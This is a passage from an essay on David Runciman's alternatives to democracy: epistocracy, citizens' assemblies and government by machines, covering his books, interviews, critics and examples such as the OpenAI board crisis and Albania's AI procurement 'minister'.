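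*Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy* (Gibbons, 2021) uses this gap to defend a more modest scheme. Social scientists may disagree about free trade, but nobody who checks will disagree about who the senators are or what the budget contains. Voters who get these facts wrong may blame the wrong politician or support a candidate whose plans they would hate. A test could therefore cover only plain facts. Reiss's argument is a serious objection to a board of economists but a much weaker one to a test like this. But Gibbons leaves open whether voters who pass would make better decisions, and unless they would, there is little reason to give them more power.

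The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, doubts that they would. People mostly vote with the groups they identify with, and better information often just gives them better arguments for what they already believed. Excluding people with low scores would therefore mainly weaken the groups they belong to. Those groups can gain from voting even when their members know little about policy, because many members follow leaders who know more and because politicians fear losing the groups' support.

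Bagg concedes a great deal to Brennan about voter ignorance. He defends universal suffrage because it denies power to elites, and he worries mainly about what incumbents would do with a test. Brennan guesses that American Democrats would prefer a very low or very high educational requirement and Republicans something in the middle, such as a high-school diploma. Bagg points out that a party with a small, temporary majority could then set the requirement to suit its own supporters, win by more at the next election, and adjust it again.

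Ordinary gerrymandering is limited because politicians must divide a fixed set of voters among districts, whereas "epistemic" gerrymandering would change who the voters are. Parties would also spend heavily on coaching their supporters for the test, which would make them more dependent on rich donors. Bagg thinks using complex algorithms to correct the results by group would only create more chances to cheat.

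Brennan has suggested using questions from the existing citizenship exam, or letting citizens vote on what counts as competence. He thinks people can define a good voter even if they can't judge trade policy. Either method would make manipulation harder, but a majority that can choose the test can also change it. Bagg's objection seems the most serious one to the milder forms of epistocracy, because it assumes only that politicians will behave as they already do when they draw districts and write voter identification rules. It would hold even if voters were unwise and experts were useful.

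### Citizens' assemblies

One way to keep politicians away from the test is to let randomly chosen citizens write it. In *Response to Brennan*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes that Brennan accepts that such groups could help design the questionnaires, but she still finds his scheme too elitist. Her recent book, *Politics Without Politicians*, proposes replacing elected leaders altogether with people chosen by lottery. Equality by Lot welcomed a national newspaper's discussion of this proposal in its *Review of Landemore’s Politics Without Politicians in The Guardian* (2026). Some epistocrats like lotteries too. According to a post on the blog 200-Proof Liberals (2020), an "enfranchisement lottery", which draws the voters at random and then prepares them to vote, seems to avoid the demographic objection.

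Runciman had told Fitch that Britain needed to try more active forms of consultation and deliberation, not just referendums. He returned to the idea on 21 September 2025, in an episode of Past Present Future with Claudia Chwalisz, who runs DemocracyNext. They discussed citizens' assemblies, which work like juries for political questions. A random draw picks the members, who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Chwalisz told Stefanotti, in *Citizens' Assemblies*, that members think more about the public good because they don't have to worry about re-election or pay for a campaign.

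Epistocracy gives more power to people who are already informed, whereas an assembly informs ordinary people. People outside the assembly keep their votes, and nobody has to rank citizens by competence. A society can convene a new assembly for each new problem instead of relying on experts chosen for the last one. Experts still matter, since somebody decides what evidence the members hear, but the members can question the experts and reach their own view.

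Runciman asked Chwalisz what would make politicians listen to an assembly rather than to their electorates. This is a hard question because most voters have not heard the evidence. If a hundred citizens study a policy and come to support it while most voters still oppose it, those voters could make much the same complaint as the losers in the invented election. The assembly's supporters would have a better reply than the statisticians, since its members actually learned the facts and changed their minds. But a politician who followed the assembly's advice would still have to face everyone else at the next election.

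## Liberation by technology and rule by machines

Liberated technology, the last of Runciman's alternatives, would let ordinary people do much less politics, whereas citizens' assemblies would have them do more. The term covers two rather different futures. In one, digital technology frees people from having to share a single politics, and they live by the rules of whatever groups they choose to join. In the other, governments survive but pass much of their problem-solving to machines. The second future lacks the freedom of the first, because people can leave an online community they dislike but can't leave a machine that runs the tax system.

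### Doing without a shared politics

In his preface, Runciman promises alternatives ranging from twenty-first century authoritarianism to "twenty-first century anarchism". One version of this anarchism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagined people founding communities to suit their own idea of a good life and leaving them when they liked, with a minimal state to protect them from force and fraud. In a review of Runciman's book for the libertarian Cato Institute, Pierre Lemieux notes that Runciman discusses this utopia briefly and dismisses it, perhaps as impractical.

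Technology removes some of the practical difficulty, since joining an online community is much easier than moving house. It may also remove the need to work. In a hostile Goodreads review, Charles Haywood describes the result as a world where everyone is free to ignore democracy and the state. He thinks no state would permit it, because people want power over each other.

Runciman also draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that people are too attached to the idea that they remain one person throughout their lives. Most people feel closer to the person they will be in twenty years than to the stranger in the next seat. Runciman rejects this feeling in a passage that appears in Cosic's review essay *Exhortations to the Resistance*: "I am not the me I will be in the future." He sees a case for "some disaggregation of individual identity", because people who held their identity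 more loosely might care more about people distant from them in space and time.

Parfit expected moral progress among people who could see each other as equals, but Runciman points out that digital technology is already dividing people's lives up while inequality grows. Cosic adds that abstract ideas about the self come more easily to educated people, and education already divides voters more than age or class does.

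Elections pose another difficulty. If Runciman is right that losers stay loyal because they expect another chance, a voter who truly saw her future self as someone else would have less reason to wait for it.

Runciman's chapter also covers accelerationism, the view that people should speed up technological change instead of restraining it, and the Italian Futurists, who worshipped machines and speed. According to *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a summary written for effective altruists, the Futurists' party merged with Mussolini's fascists in 1919. The Futurists thus ended up in one of the most controlling political movements of the century rather than escaping politics through machines, though one precedent isn't enough to condemn everyone who likes fast technology.

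People who had gone their separate ways would still share a climate, a financial system and the risk of war, and someone or something would have to manage these.

### The state was already a machine

Runciman doesn't think government by machine would be new, because people have long lived among "immensely powerful, unthinking machines", as he calls states and corporations in the extract from his book that The Economist published. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called the state an automaton, with no thoughts except those its human members put into it. Its job is to take in the wishes of mistrustful people and produce decisions that don't set them fighting. Ancient states, with their politics of direct human contact, had not managed this for long. Hobbes wanted the machine to look human, because it had to control humans, and to be frightening enough that no individual would challenge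 it.

The German sociologist Max Weber saw machinery in democracy too, describing parties as machines for winning and holding power and bureaucracy as an "iron cage". His contemporary Gandhi wanted to escape this machinery, but Weber could not see how a modern society would function without it, and Runciman agrees with Weber. Runciman also has some sympathy for Jeremy Bentham, the reformer whose critics mocked him as a calculating machine. Bentham wanted politics to follow formulas because he hoped that making it less human would free it from prejudice and lead it to treat people more humanely.

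Hobbes feared corporations more than any other machine. People set them up for their own convenience but may end up serving them. Corporations have no conscience, and some seem almost immortal. Siemens and Allianz survived the destruction of Germany in the first half of the twentieth century and are still among its biggest companies. Corporations also multiply, forming shells within shells that hide what their owners are doing. Runciman points out that earlier generations feared from companies much of what people now fear from AI.

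The state eventually brought powerful companies under control. The East India Company raised taxes and fought wars until Britain nationalised it in 1858, and Theodore Roosevelt broke up American monopolies at the start of the twentieth century. Runciman credits the American political machine, with Roosevelt as its human face, for breaking up the monopolies. He is less sure that it can do the same to the technology companies, which have combined once separate kinds of power. He told Wilkinson that being Mark Zuckerberg is like being Rockefeller and Hearst at once, because Zuckerberg owns both the digital oil wells and printing presses.

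This history answers the complaint that liberated technology would replace something human with something mechanical. But the old state machine runs on people, and clerks, judges and soldiers sometimes refuse to do what it requires. If software replaces the clerks, nobody in that role is left to refuse. Hobbes's state always risked becoming too much like the things it was built to control, and buying their software could quickly make it so.

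### Which machines control which

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, extended the argument to AI. He calls states and corporations "both like and unlike AIs" (Kirkus Reviews, *The Handover*). They join ordinary people into artificial persons that can pursue a project for longer than a human lifetime and process more information than any individual could. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Handover*, he expects AI to make life more impersonal, as states and corporations already have. He predicts that states and corporations will fight increasingly hard over the benefits of AI, and that humanity's future will depend more on how they interact with thinking machines than on anyone's personal dealings with AI (BookBrowse, *Book Summary and Reviews of The Handover by David Runciman*).

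He explained the idea to the journalist Helen Lewis in November 2023, in a conversation published as *Lewis-Runciman transcript*. People who study existential risk worry mainly about killer robots, climate change, engineered or accidental disease, and nuclear war. Runciman said that all four are in the hands of states and corporations. If robots do kill everyone, he said, it will be because people lost control of the political and economic machines that organise their world. Likewise, he argued, a president's nuclear button works only because a large bureaucracy is ready to carry out the order, so a country that wants to be safer should change the bureaucracy as well as choose its presidents carefully.

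Runciman proposes designing institutions that control AI, and he thinks redesigning an organisation is easier than changing human behaviour. He cites a rough estimate that a hundred corporations are responsible, mostly indirectly, for 70% of carbon emissions. He thinks redesigning those corporations would be intensely political, but less hopeless than changing the habits of billions of people.

The example he used that evening has aged badly. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Runciman concluded that a company's internal structure matters as much as its algorithm or the intelligence of the people who built it. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Organisations still settled the matter, as Runciman would expect, but the board's formal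 power to dismiss Altman mattered less than Microsoft's ability to hire the staff. The board had that power partly so that it could put safety ahead of profit, and its failure to use it successfully suggests that good institutional design requires more than the right formal rules.

Runciman relies on the state to check corporations. He told Lewis that even the most powerful companies lack an army and a currency, and that the US Treasury stopped Libra, the currency Zuckerberg proposed. Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, complains that Runciman never questions the state's supremacy and ignores its injustices. Lemieux makes a similar complaint from a libertarian position, arguing that people can easily leave Facebook but not the state, and that only the state has prisons.

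Runciman himself supplied some evidence for these critics. He told Lewis that China and the United States are racing to remove people from military decisions. In a game of chicken, a robot won't hesitate to press the button, so the side with fewer humans involved makes the more believable threat. A state might therefore win every contest with its corporations and still leave its citizens with less say over what the machines do. China's surveillance of its own people also supports this conclusion.

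### A partial democratic package

In 2018 Runciman found liberated technology both more hopeful and more frightening than the other two alternatives. He thought it might eventually give people something better than democracy does now, but that its failures could be worse than anything they have known. He told The Economist that democracy surely has alternatives, since nobody should expect the politics of the past century to last forever, and that technology "could still set us free". But he said that what blocks the way to a better politics "is, as always, politics", so anyone who wants to replace elections would presumably have to win some first.

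Runciman warns against bypassing politics. He told Fitch that much of society's creative thinking went through politics in the late twentieth century, but that in this century it may bypass politics altogether. "I'm enough of a conservative to consider that a big risk", he said. In the book he insists that only politics can rescue politics. Lemieux quotes this line and disagrees, because he thinks private and voluntary activity could usefully replace a good deal of politics.

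So a politician would have to work within the existing system to offer voters less of it. Runciman calls this a "partial democratic package" and says a politician would have to be "really brave" to propose it. Machines would take over some functions of the state, and voters would get an enhanced version of whatever remained. People would use what today's machines lack, such as storytelling, empathy and a feeling for how varied human lives are, to give the machines' solutions a political meaning.

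In Cohen and Runciman's Boston Review piece, he gave one example of how the parts might separate. Democracy may not be suited to governing the internet, but people might try out new forms of democratic power within an internet that some world body governed. The example also shows why it would be hard to persuade voters to accept the offer, since they can see quite clearly that they would lose control over the rules and would gain only a set of experiments that nobody has yet designed.

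In 2018 Runciman thought intelligent robots were "still some way off", and he worried more about semi-intelligent machines quietly taking decisions that people were too busy to take. AI systems now write software, work on long tasks with little supervision, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the brave politicians who were the other side of the bargain have yet to appear.

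### The election of 2053

Runciman ends the book with a sketch of inauguration day, 20 January 2053, in which American democracy is surviving and failing at the same time. He told Joshua Cohen, editor-in-chief of Boston Review, that people can know almost nothing about the second half of this century, but the date of a presidential inauguration is fairly fixed.

The new president has won by a process that most people accept as democratic. Small reforms have changed the electoral college, the old parties no longer control the contest, and independents and pop stars run for office with new campaign technology. Each election since 2018 has felt like the one that would finally put the country back on track, but none of the winners has addressed the big problems of work, climate and technology. Some problems may be getting solved, but elections have little to do with it.

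Cohen pointed out that nothing has gone wrong in this story by the minimal definition of democracy from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw it as a competition for votes. Runciman replied that even for Schumpeter a change of government was supposed to change something. Digital technology offers people more solutions and more ways to speak, but no assurance that the two will be connected. Gray thought the 2053 ceremony "a reasonable enough bet" and asked what sort of democracy would be holding it.

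By Runciman's test, democracy has not yet been completely hollowed out. When the presidency changed hands in January 2025, American policy on tariffs, immigration and foreign aid changed within weeks. Many people hated the results, but the election was clearly more than a ritual.

Cohen also doubted that technical problems have to escape democratic control. Nuclear weapons were always a subject for specialists, yet the disarmament movements of the 1980s arguably affected what governments did with them. Successful movements also tend to come as a surprise. In 1951, for example, people were not predicting the civil rights movement. Runciman admitted that the nuclear age is "the big counter-example" to his argument, since democracy flourished in it. But protesters then knew whom to address, because two superpowers held the weapons. He thinks that democracies could cope with harder problems if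 their institutions were strong, or with weaker institutions if the problems were familiar, but that they now have to face harder problems with weaker institutions.

Cohen has the stronger argument about AI. Voters in the 1980s did not need to understand warhead design to want fewer warheads. They needed a simple demand and somebody to make it to. In that respect AI looks more like the Cold War than like climate change, because a fairly small number of well-known companies and governments build the most powerful AI systems, whereas carbon emissions come from everywhere.

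### Explaining decisions and answering for them

In his interview with Runciman, Fitch described the politicians of this future as "explainers-in-chief", who understand the machines' solutions and communicate them to everyone else. Explanation alone would not give those solutions much authority, just as a press officer's explanations don't give her employer the right to make decisions. A minister's explanation carries more weight because she could have rejected the decision, and because voters can throw out her government if they think she should have. If she had no power to reject the machines' solutions, her explanations would carry no more weight than a press officer's.

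A minister might keep the legal power to overrule the machine and still lose it in practice. If the machine is usually right, she will take all the blame when she overrules it and is wrong, so most of the time she will approve what it recommends. To disagree sensibly, she would also have to follow its reasoning. Otherwise she is like voters under enlightened preference voting, who can check the sums but not the assumption behind them.

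Fitch suggested that a better job for elected people would be deciding which problems most need solving, so that societies don't drift towards the ones their machines happen to be good at. Many central banks already work a little like this, with politicians setting an inflation target and officials choosing the interest rate that should meet it. A government that chose the aims would be making real decisions and could defend them as its own. But aims and methods are hard to separate. A machine told to cut hospital waiting times has to rank patients, and how it ranks them is as much a political matter as the target itself.

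Pride may also turn voters against rule by experts. In a story Cosic quotes from the book, Weber asked some American workers why they kept electing barely qualified politicians. They answered that they could spit on the officials they had, whereas trained officials like Germany's would spit on them. Runciman thinks this pride still drives representative democracy. A machine might offend voters less than a human expert does, because it belongs to no social class and cannot sneer. But the machine's owners can sneer at voters, who would soon find out who those owners were.

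In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement and promised that it would make state contracts free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's website. Rama said the ministries would hand over decisions on tenders to Diella in stages, but the government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system.

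Procurement is a sensible place to try this, since bids come with prices and written criteria, and a program has no relatives to favor. But officials still write the criteria and enter the data, and anyone who wanted to rig a contract could do so at either step. Under the decree, Rama answers to voters, who can vote him out if they don't like the results. That is not much help to a company that has just lost a contract it deserved to win, because it needs reasons it can challenge and a person with the power to change the decision.
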